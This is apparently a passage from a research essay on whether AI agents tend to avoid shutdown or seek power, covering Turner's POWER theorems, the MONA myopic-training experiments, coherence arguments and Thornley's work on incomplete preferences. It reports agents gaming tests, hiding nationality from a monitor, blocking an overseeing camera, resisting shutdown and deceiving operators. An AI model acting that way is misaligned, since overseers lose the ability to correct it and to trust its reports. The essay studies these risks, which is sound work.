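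With uniform rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and a corner of the right room has a POWER of 2/3. The corner of the left room where the agent can stay has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next move, but falls toward 7/12 for a very patient one, because it can't stay in the other corner even when the reward there is higher.

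The right room contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in the left room, so going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. Direct calculation with uniform rewards shows that each of the three actions is optimal a third of the time at γ = 0. As γ approaches 1, going right is optimal about 47% of the time, going left 29%, and shutting down 24%.

Shutdown needs a separate theorem because relabelling states cannot turn the path to shutdown into the path through a room. An agent that shuts down settles at once, while one that enters a room must pass through the entrance before it can settle anywhere. This difference doesn't matter at γ = 1, where only the agent's long-run average reward counts. For this case, Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay forever, as long as there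 are others. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room and move on, but it can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In their larger example, Pac-Man, an agent that survives can reach thousands of long-run results, while one that a ghost catches has only the "game over" screen.

Thorstad describes the two-room example as if most reward functions favoured both rooms over shutdown at any discount factor. That goes beyond what Turner and colleagues prove, and the corresponding claim is false in the running example. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 100, 99.9, 99, 90 and 0 to "ready", "off", a, b and c. When γ = 0.5, stopping is optimal in 66 of them. Most of these rewards are nearly equal, so the agent mainly needs to avoid the bad ones, and continuing forces it to pass through "ready" whatever the reward there. As γ approaches 1, the number of assignments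 in which stopping is optimal falls to 30.

The shutdown result is therefore about very patient agents. By continuity, an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues left it to future work to show the same for optimal behaviour. Their theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely. They warn that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. (Turner later argued that trained systems do not generally aim at reward at all, a point that belongs with agents that do not maximise.)

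### Short-sighted agents

If patience makes shutdown so unattractive, one response is to build myopic agents, which have a discount factor of 0. This would weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown but wouldn't make an agent accept it. In the running example, a myopic agent with random goals still continues half the time, because "ready" may give a higher reward than "off". The result also depends on what counts as one step. If the agent chose whether to continue and which command to issue in a single step, it would compare a, b, c and "off" directly, and would continue 75% of the time.

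The main advantage of myopia is that a small incentive can outweigh all the agent's other incentives. Suppose the operators add a one-off bonus of 1 for stopping. Every myopic agent in the example then stops, since no reward is larger than 1. But an agent with γ = 0.99 still continues about 74% of the time, because the extra reward from a slightly better state accumulates at every step.

A purely myopic agent would be poor at any task that requires planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way round this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". During training, the agent chooses each action to maximise only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

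reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a plan that its designers would not want and that needs at least two steps to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they aren't part of what it maximises. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for instance by misleading the overseer.

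Experiments in three environments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The difference was whether training gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

In the coding environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs for each method. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

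In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively and to use that wording as a signal to reject them. A monitor checking for references to nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

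The third environment was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

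These three experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but they use problems designed to reward cheating, and the two with language models have only two steps each. A fourth experiment tested whether bidders would collude across a series of auctions, but it was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either.

Myopic training makes the agent safer only if the overseer judges plans by whether they look sensible, instead of by the results they produce. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by letting a frozen model make the decision and then checking the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, even though its training was myopic. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval for an action equals the total future reward that the best far-sighted policy would obtain after it, the myopic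 agent behaves exactly like a far-sighted one. In the running example, it would go back to continuing with probability 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests. It doesn't guarantee that the agent has no long-term goals, because it removes only the incentive for them that training would otherwise provide. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and meant it for much more capable ones.

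### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems in 2024 and narrowed them to three in his 2026 revision. One of those he dropped was that reinforcement learning is too simple a model for an agent clever enough to threaten humanity. This was probably the weakest, because a Markov decision process describes the problem the agent faces and doesn't limit how cleverly the agent can reason about it.

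The most straightforward of the three that remain is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about takeover. Their result answers the objection that we could always switch off an AI that tried to take over, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that POWER is simply a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to save the whales.

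The best reply is that the theorem for γ = 1 isn't limited to off switches. It applies to any irreversible choice in which one option offers a relabelled copy of the other's long-run outcomes, as well as additional outcomes. If seizing control of the world were such a choice, patient agents would tend to seize it, but someone would have to show that it is. Gallow points out that disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

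Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish a tendency towards takeover. But I think the shutdown result still matters, because operators need a working off switch to correct faults much milder than takeover.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the threat looks too easy to fix. The fix is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem about options favours going there. In the running example, if stopping gives the agent a choice of 27 dream states instead of one "off" state, the probability of continuing in the limit as γ approaches 1 is 10% instead of 75%.

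Thorstad sees two possible responses. A defender of the theorem could accept the result, in which case designers can remove the threat by building a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, as the original argument about shutdown did.

The second response seems better, and it requires the defender to concede less than Thorstad suggests. Plausible goals are more sensitive to some differences than to others. Many goals would depend on whether a world has more hospitals or more paperclips, but very few would depend on the difference between the 14th sheep and the 15th. If we count only differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals, continuing still offers more than Dreamland does. However, the argument then depends on which goals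 are likely, so it no longer follows from the structure of the environment alone.

The example also depends on the agent having to choose at the start. If the agent could continue and enter Dreamland later, it could still reach every long-run result that Dreamland offers, and a patient agent would lose almost nothing by waiting.

### Permuted goals and trained goals

The remaining objection, which underlies Thorstad's example of the old lady, is that permuting an agent's goals doesn't show that it could easily have had the permuted ones. His 2024 paper also rules out reading the count as a prediction about an agent with given beliefs about its rewards. Such an agent maximises its expected reward under those beliefs, and what it would have done under a permutation of them doesn't affect its choices. The count therefore bears on AI risk only together with a claim about training, which the model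 does not include.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting permutations doesn't show how hard it is.

A stronger reply is based on the goals that training leaves open. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Goals that assign the same values to everything in the training data can still assign different values to states that never came up, and an argument from symmetry is more plausible for those states. Thorstad himself cites an example of this,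 in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it also came to value collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

He answers that this was a very simple system, and that exposure to a wider range of situations leaves less room for such errors. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own, but it counts against the idea that training produces goals at random. Even among goals that fit the training data equally well, training may strongly favour some over others. Until we know which ones, the permutation count doesn't give a probability that a trained system will resist shutdown.

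## Agents that care about the whole trajectory

An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards cares about the states it passes through as well as the one it ends in, but each state carries the same reward wherever it occurs in the trajectory. If utility doesn't have to be a sum of fixed state rewards, an agent can assign a separate utility to every possible trajectory. It might value a particular order of events, a promise kept along the way, or a certain sequence of movements for its own sake. Such an agent can behave in any way at all and still be coherent.

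### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the theorems about POWER, made this point in 2018 with a simple construction. Take any policy. For each history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. No other behaviour scores more, so the agent maximises U. If some paths last longer than others, an agent could gain by breaking the policy once to reach a longer path. Giving every step after the first departure a score of 0 removes that incentive. In the running example, suppose the policy is to stop and then issue command 2, or to issue command 1 if the agent has continued instead. The path "stop, command 2" scores 2, and every other path scores 1 or 0.

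The same recipe works for a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks whichever option has the label "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and nobody can exploit them in the sense that matters for the coherence argument. Even Yudkowsky's pizza eater can be coherent. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run to and from the kitchen. This customer is paying pennies for entertainment and has lost nothing by their own standards.

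Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds, because it only describes agents that already rank outcomes. But it implies much less when the outcomes are whole histories. In a deterministic world that the agent predicts perfectly, there are no lotteries to compare, and the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking. Even that can't be checked against behaviour, because no history happens twice. Pineapple pizza after one swap is a different outcome from pineapple pizza after four, so the choices never form a cycle. Shah adds that anyone who fears advanced AI would presumably fear it in a deterministic world too, and that it would be strange if a consistent ranking were enough to show that a machine would kill us all.

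A related worry, that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic, is plausible if the function gets a broad concept wrong, such as what makes a life go well. But if a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the mistake leads to nothing worse than that minor injury.

Shah thought that people probably would build agents with goals, and he did not conclude that AI is safe. He claimed that the argument needs the extra premise that the agent cares about outcomes, and that no coherence theorem establishes this premise. This seems right, and the main replies are best read as attempts to support the premise in other ways.

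### Can the missing premise be supplied?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the construction shows only what is logically possible. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. An agent also isn't coherent just because an observer can explain its behaviour as coherent, since that depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce the behaviour.

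Her example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, if it can notice the problem, and its makers and users have a similar reason to change it.

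Grace also argues that such repairs would usually make an agent more goal-directed. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. The repaired creature is similar to the old one but wastes less, so it is more effective at moving the world in the direction it already favoured. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses, and acknowledges that the pressure toward coherence has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

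This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the construction makes coherence irrelevant. But it starts with an agent that already cares about money, memberships and balls, so AI Impacts limits the claim to systems that are at least minimally goal-directed to begin with. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no incoherence to repair. Its owner, having refused to pay $13 for a red ball, might still want to change the agent after finding that it bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

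Another way to fill the gap is to assume that the utility function is simple. A utility function that gives every history its own arbitrary number soon becomes too large to store. With 16 possible observations at each step, there are about 10⁶⁰ observation histories after 50 steps, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any function that a real machine represents must therefore be much simpler, and Shah agrees that simple, explicitly represented utility functions would probably lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time. But a machine need not represent a utility function, and simple machines can behave without pursuing a goal. A random number generator connected to some motors is very simple, and it just produces twitching. "Always choose A" is also a simple rule. Simplicity therefore rules out most of the functions in Shah's construction, but it doesn't show that the remaining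 ones are about outcomes.

The most direct reply appeals to training. If developers reward a system for finishing a program or making a profit, training will remove habits that waste effort, including a preference for trading in circles. A system selected for its results on long tasks could well come to care about results. This looks like the best of the three replies for AI built that way, but it is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and coherence theorems establish neither. It is also weaker for AI trained with approval-based methods such as MONA.

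### States, observations and actions

Suppose an agent has a utility function we know nothing about. Whether it tends to avoid shutdown then depends on which differences can affect its utility. Turner compared three cases, using an agent that watches a small black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control to the end.

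With an image of two pixels by two, the agent has four possible actions at each step. If utility attaches to **observation histories**, dying leaves the agent with one possible result, while surviving leaves it 49 free choices among four pixels. Each sequence of flips produces a different sequence of images, so survival allows 4⁴⁹ results, or about 3 × 10²⁹. By a relabelling argument like the one Turner and colleagues used for rewards, almost every relabelling of any utility function favours survival.

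With rewards for states, a very patient agent cares only about the image it ends up staying in. Turner counts 16 possible images if the agent survives and one if it dies. The tendency to survive remains, but is far weaker than with rewards for observation histories.

The tendency to favour survival disappears when utility attaches to **action-observation histories**, which record what the agent did as well as what it saw. After death, flipping pixel 3 and flipping pixel 4 look identical through the webcam but count as different histories, so each first move leads to exactly 4⁴⁹ histories. Pairing these off and swapping their utilities turns every utility function that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa, so neither outcome is favoured by more functions than the other.

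| Utility attaches to | Results after dying | Results after surviving | Share of relabellings that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| States (very patient agent) | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | at least 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

The shares in the table ignore ties. The count of 16 images is also too high, because an agent that must flip exactly one pixel at every step can finish on only eight of them. The number of flips determines whether the final number of black pixels is odd or even. Correcting the count lowers the first share to 8/9 and leaves the order of the three cases unchanged.

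Turner concluded that the tendency to survive comes from caring about observations or states of the world. An agent that optimised a random function of everything, including its own actions, would appear to twitch at random. Chess programs illustrate the first point. A program that gives every position a random score still plays better the further ahead it searches. Moves that leave more continuations open are more likely to lead to a very high score, so the program keeps its pieces mobile.

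The running example has six action histories, three that begin with "continue" and three that begin with "stop". If their utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each history is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of continuing is 1/2. If the agent doesn't distinguish between commands issued after "stop", the three "stop" histories count as one and the chance returns to 3/4. The off switch is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the agent might care which useless command it issued after shutdown.

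This makes the result awkward for both sides. Adding a device that does nothing but record every action would remove the survival tendency among random utility functions over the states of the enlarged world. But it is hard to believe that the device would make a real AI any less inclined to avoid shutdown. The even split comes from a distribution in which nearly every goal depends heavily on the record, unlike most goals we can describe in a sentence.

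### Gallow's one-off decisions

Gallow reaches a similar result but starts with single decisions. He calls a decision a "small world" decision if some possible world, as the model describes it, could result from more than one available act. In a "grand world" decision this can't happen, because each world's description includes the agent's act, or enough about its consequences to identify it. He prefers grand worlds because they let the agent care about which act it performs.

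He then assumes that we know nothing about the agent's desires, and makes this precise with three main conditions. Every world has the same expected desirability, μ. The probabilities are symmetric, so a world's desirability is as likely to be x above μ as x below it. And the desirabilities of different worlds are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes others.

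Proposition 3 states that, under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the other way round, whatever the acts are and however good or bad their consequences look to us. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent scores, each symmetric about μ. Subtracting μ from every score leaves that difference unchanged, so it is symmetric about zero. The proposition holds in small worlds too. No act can therefore have more than an even chance of being the agent's favourite, because the agent would have to prefer it to every alternative, and the chance of preferring it to any given one is only half.

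With three or more acts, some can still be likelier favourites than others. For Proposition 4, Gallow adds the assumption that the scores all follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of act A then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(P_A(W₁)² + P_A(W₂)² + …)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. The square root is 1 when A leads to one world for certain, and 1/2 when it spreads its probability evenly over four. An act that leaves less to chance therefore has a wider range of possible expected utilities, which makes it likelier to be the best option and also likelier to be the worst. Suppose one act has a certain result and each of two others leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, with no overlap between them. The certain act is the favourite about 40% of the time, and the others about 30% each.

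Proposition 5 shows that in a grand world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Small world decisions have no such minimum. For example, if the agent can bring about any world for certain, no desires could make a gamble among those worlds better than every certain act. In a grand world decision, the gamble could be best because the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen.

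Gallow doubts that a bias towards certainty would do much to favour the usual convergent means. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict its later choices, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent in existence may do so too. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them could depend heavily on how they responded. A bias towards an option can also leave that option unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

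These results don't conflict with Tarsney's finding that random agents favour positions with more power. Proposition 3 compares acts whose consequences are fixed lotteries. "Continue" in the running example lets the agent pick from three results later, and that further choice is what can raise its chance above one half. (Gallow also studies sequences of choices, and finds a bias towards keeping options open, but the details depend on how agents treat their plans.)

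### Do goals treat similar worlds alike?

The independence condition is the most doubtful part of this. If we learn that an agent loves a world with a million paperclips, we would expect it to like a world that differs only in the position of one speck of dust. Gallow's own examples of alien goals, such as calculating the digits of pi or putting the Nike logo on the moon, all depend on only a few features of the world.

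Gallow could answer that we shouldn't project human ideas of similarity onto an alien mind. A goal that seems arbitrary to us might depend on differences we ignore. That is a fair reason not to be confident about which differences matter, but assuming independence isn't neutral either. It makes it almost certain that the agent has a separate attitude to every speck of dust, which effectively excludes nearly all the goals people have worried about.

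The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose the utilities of all six histories are normally distributed with the same mean and spread. The three histories that begin with "continue" lead to different final states, so let their utilities be independent. The three that begin with "stop" all end in "off", so let their utilities be correlated with one another.

| Correlation among the "stop" histories | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
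|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 50% | 58% | 68% | 73% | 75% |

Even a modest correlation brings back part of the tendency to continue, and an agent that hardly cares about pointless commands behaves much like one that cares only about the final state. Proposition 3 holds under correlation as long as the whole distribution is symmetric about μ, so fixed lotteries still split evenly. But correlation undermines the idea that actions that make no difference to the world should count for as much as actions that do.

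The objection favours Bostrom, but it doesn't restore his conclusion, because similarity can also make continuing less likely. If a, b and c differed only in ways that are relevant to few goals, while "off" were very different from all three, the three continuing histories would count almost as one. The chance of continuing would then fall towards one half. As with Thorstad's Dreamland, the answer depends on which differences are likely to be relevant to the agent's goals.

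### A goal that includes human control

If an agent can care about how things happen, designers may be able to use that. Byrnes uses "consequentialism" for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. He doubts that an agent with only such preferences could be corrigible. A corrigible agent would let people switch it off or change its goals, and it would repair a broken off switch. It would not press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to.

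He sketches a paperclip maker that scores each plan on how well it fits each of two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The second idea covers what happens along the way as well as the final result. If an AI seized power now and handed it back much later, humans would end up in control, but they would not have remained in control.

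A simple version works in the running example. Let the utilities of a, b, c and "off" be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the operators have asked the agent to stop, and add a bonus w to its utility for doing so. The probability of continuing is

(1 − w) − (1 − w⁴)/4

for w between 0 and 1. It falls from 75% with no bonus to about 50% when w = 0.25 and 27% when w = 0.5, and reaches zero when w = 1. A bonus of 1 is reliable here, as it was for myopic agents, only because no final state is worth more than that.

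Byrnes considers several difficulties. An AI might rewrite itself to drop the concern for control, but he expects it to reject any plan to do so, because the plan would score badly on control. It could still make such a change by accident. He accepts that an AI that also wants other things would make fewer paperclips than a rival that wanted only paperclips. He argues that the mixed agent could still plan, invent and do research, since people have mixed preferences and have invented rocket engines. He leaves open how the AI would learn the idea of human control, and what it would do in strange situations where that idea stops making sense.

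One reader of Byrnes's post objected that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already used utility functions over histories or rewards at every step, so a narrow focus on future states can't fully explain why the problem remained unsolved. Byrnes accepted the correction. Another reader complained that the proposal hides the difficulty in the step that combines the scores. Giving control too much weight may make the agent useless, while giving it too little may let the agent take many small steps that each look acceptable but together leave people powerless. Without a worked mathematical example, nobody can tell whether any weight in between is safe.

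A third objection is that a ranking of single histories doesn't straightforwardly express what people want from an off switch. Suppose an agent ranks three histories. In the best, nobody presses the switch. In the second, somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. In the worst, somebody presses it and the agent keeps running. This agent will shut down once somebody has pressed the switch, but beforehand it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it, perhaps by deceiving them. If the first two histories swapped places, it would have a reason to get the switch pressed. People want an agent that would shut down if they pressed the switch and that doesn't try to influence whether they press it. That requirement is about what would happen in more than one possible history.

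Byrnes replied that he was only rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, and didn't have a plan that he knew would work. He later became somewhat more sceptical of the approach. His rebuttal succeeds because coherence doesn't force an agent to care only about the distant future, so it can't by itself rule out a coherent agent that values human control. More recent work has gone further towards specifying such an agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without losing performance. The method relies on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, so it builds the missing "what would happen if" into the goal.

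## Agents with gaps in their preferences

The agents discussed so far care about different things, but they can all compare any two options, as the completeness axiom requires. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent that violates this axiom, so risk arguments that assume an expected utility maximiser don't apply to it directly. But such an agent might have reason to complete its preferences if incompleteness exposed it to money pumps. Whether it would do so matters in practice because one of the most detailed proposals for building agents that allow shutdown relies on their preferences staying incomplete.

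### Gaps and indifference

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option. For example, someone who is indifferent between two identical ten-dollar notes will prefer whichever one comes with an extra dime. If the agent has a preferential gap, at least some improvements to one option still leave it without a preference.

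The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates a gap in preferences with ice cream in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). On Monday he chooses at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has chocolate chips, and he chooses at random between pistachio and mint chocolate chip. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably picks mint chocolate chip over plain mint. No utility function fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint chocolate chip, while mint chocolate chip would need a higher utility than mint.

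The example also answers the quick argument that an agent's preferences must be complete because it always has to choose something. An agent that chooses at random may be indifferent between the options or have a gap in its preferences, and only its further choices reveal which.

### What the coherence theorems assume

In 2023 Thornley surveyed the results that writers on AI risk cite as coherence theorems. He concluded that no theorem shows that every agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

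| Result | What it establishes | Why it leaves gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Completeness is one of the axioms, and losses play no part |
| Savage | A similar result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Losses play no part |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Another representation of preferences by probabilities and utilities | Losses play no part |
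| Dutch book arguments | Agents that break the rules of probability, or update by the wrong rule, will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

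The complete class theorem comes closest because it links domination to expected utility. But its proof assigns each policy a number for each set of circumstances the agent might be in, and if an agent has gaps in its preferences, those preferences don't determine the numbers.

Some critics thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They said most of the writers he cited claimed only that violating the axioms would make an agent lose something in some situations, which might never arise. That may be fair to the writers, but even the weaker claim needs a separate argument that gaps lead to such losses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to supply one in a 2022 book that gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. His pumps for the other three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so much of his case depends on the pump for completeness.

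### A money pump for gaps

The money pump needs an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent can't rank against either. For example, A could be mint chocolate chip ice cream, A− plain mint, and B pistachio. The agent starts with A and gets an offer to swap it for B. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then accept an offer to swap B for A− for the same reason. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with plain mint when it could have kept mint chocolate chip, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

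Unlike the pizza eater with cyclic preferences, this agent could have refused either trade without going against any of its preferences. Thornley blocks the pump with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up mint chocolate chip for pistachio keeps the pistachio.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade B, because B was worse than some A the agent had turned down, and left only C, which was worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both B and C were worse than A, so it would have kept A.

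An agent with foresight can also avoid losing money in a variant that targets transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C over A, a trader can charge it a penny to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A. An agent that foresees these trades knows that picking C would leave it with A minus two pence, so it picks A at the start. An agent that doesn't foresee them may lose money, but the loss is then at least partly due to its ignorance.

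Gustafsson objects that the rule seems to make a preference between two options depend on past events, which would be irrational. Thornley answers that an engineer need not care whether a machine is rational in this sense, only whether it can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can. This answer seems right for predictions about AI, because even if Gustafsson has identified a requirement of rationality, a system that loses nothing by violating it is under no pressure to change. The philosopher Adam Bales has also challenged the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility.

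A more direct objection is that whenever the agent lacks a preference, a trader can steer its choice toward completing a losing cycle. This strategy works against an agent that forgets what it has turned down, but not against one that follows the rule. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this defence, with theorems about when agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

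Some objections to gaps don't depend on a trader. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that gaps of a certain kind conflict with the combination of independence and negative dominance, the plausible principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. An agent with such gaps must violate at least one of these principles, however well it remembers past offers.

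### Agents that fill their own gaps

An agent that follows Thornley's rule may eventually behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. After it swaps mint chocolate chip for pistachio, it refuses plain mint, just as it would if it preferred pistachio to plain mint. Over time, its past choices might settle most of the comparisons it is likely to face. Petersen calls this "trammelling". Thornley replies that an agent can have arbitrarily many gaps, and may then behave quite differently from an expected utility maximiser.

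John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. Suppose an agent cares about speed and accuracy, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. On half the days, it can make a change that adds 3 points of speed and subtracts 1 of accuracy. On the other days, the change adds 3 points of accuracy and subtracts 1 of speed. The agent has no preference between accepting and refusing either change on its own. But always accepting gains an average of 1 point a day on both measures, while tossing a coin each time gains half a point on both, so by its own standards the agent should commit to always accepting.

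Once committed, the agent acts as if it had an exchange rate between speed and accuracy. Any rate from one-for-three to three-for-one would lead to the same choices, so the commitment fills only part of the gap in its preferences. A wider range of opportunities would narrow the gap further.

This is a better argument than the money pump, because it appeals to a gain that the agent recognises and that a good memory doesn't provide. It doesn't show that every gap will close, because it applies only if the agent foresees a mix of opportunities and finds a policy that is better in every respect it cares about. How much of a gap survives depends on which options the gap is between, so it helps to look at the gaps Thornley proposes.

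### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of a broader goal, corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their requirements: the agent must accept shutdown, repair a broken switch, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, and preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a narrower version, in which the agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

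Soares and colleagues showed that expected utility maximisers often have an incentive to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. These actions differ only in how likely they make it that the button is pressed. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

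The agent would therefore leave the button alone only if it had no preference between the two results, and the second theorem shows how rarely this happens with complete preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that can have a short or a long life and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. When a situation offers one of those pairs, the agent has a reason to tamper with the button.

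The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it would sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and doesn't care whether it shuts down at step 2 or spends that step discovering nothing and then shuts down. It will give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. An agent with very little patience would give up less, but it isn't much use.

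The second theorem depends on completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences could lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer within each length. Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an agent with one goal when the button is unpressed and another when it is pressed. He and Thornley agree at least that an agent that behaved as we want would reveal incomplete preferences.

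### Is the problem as hard as the theorems suggest?

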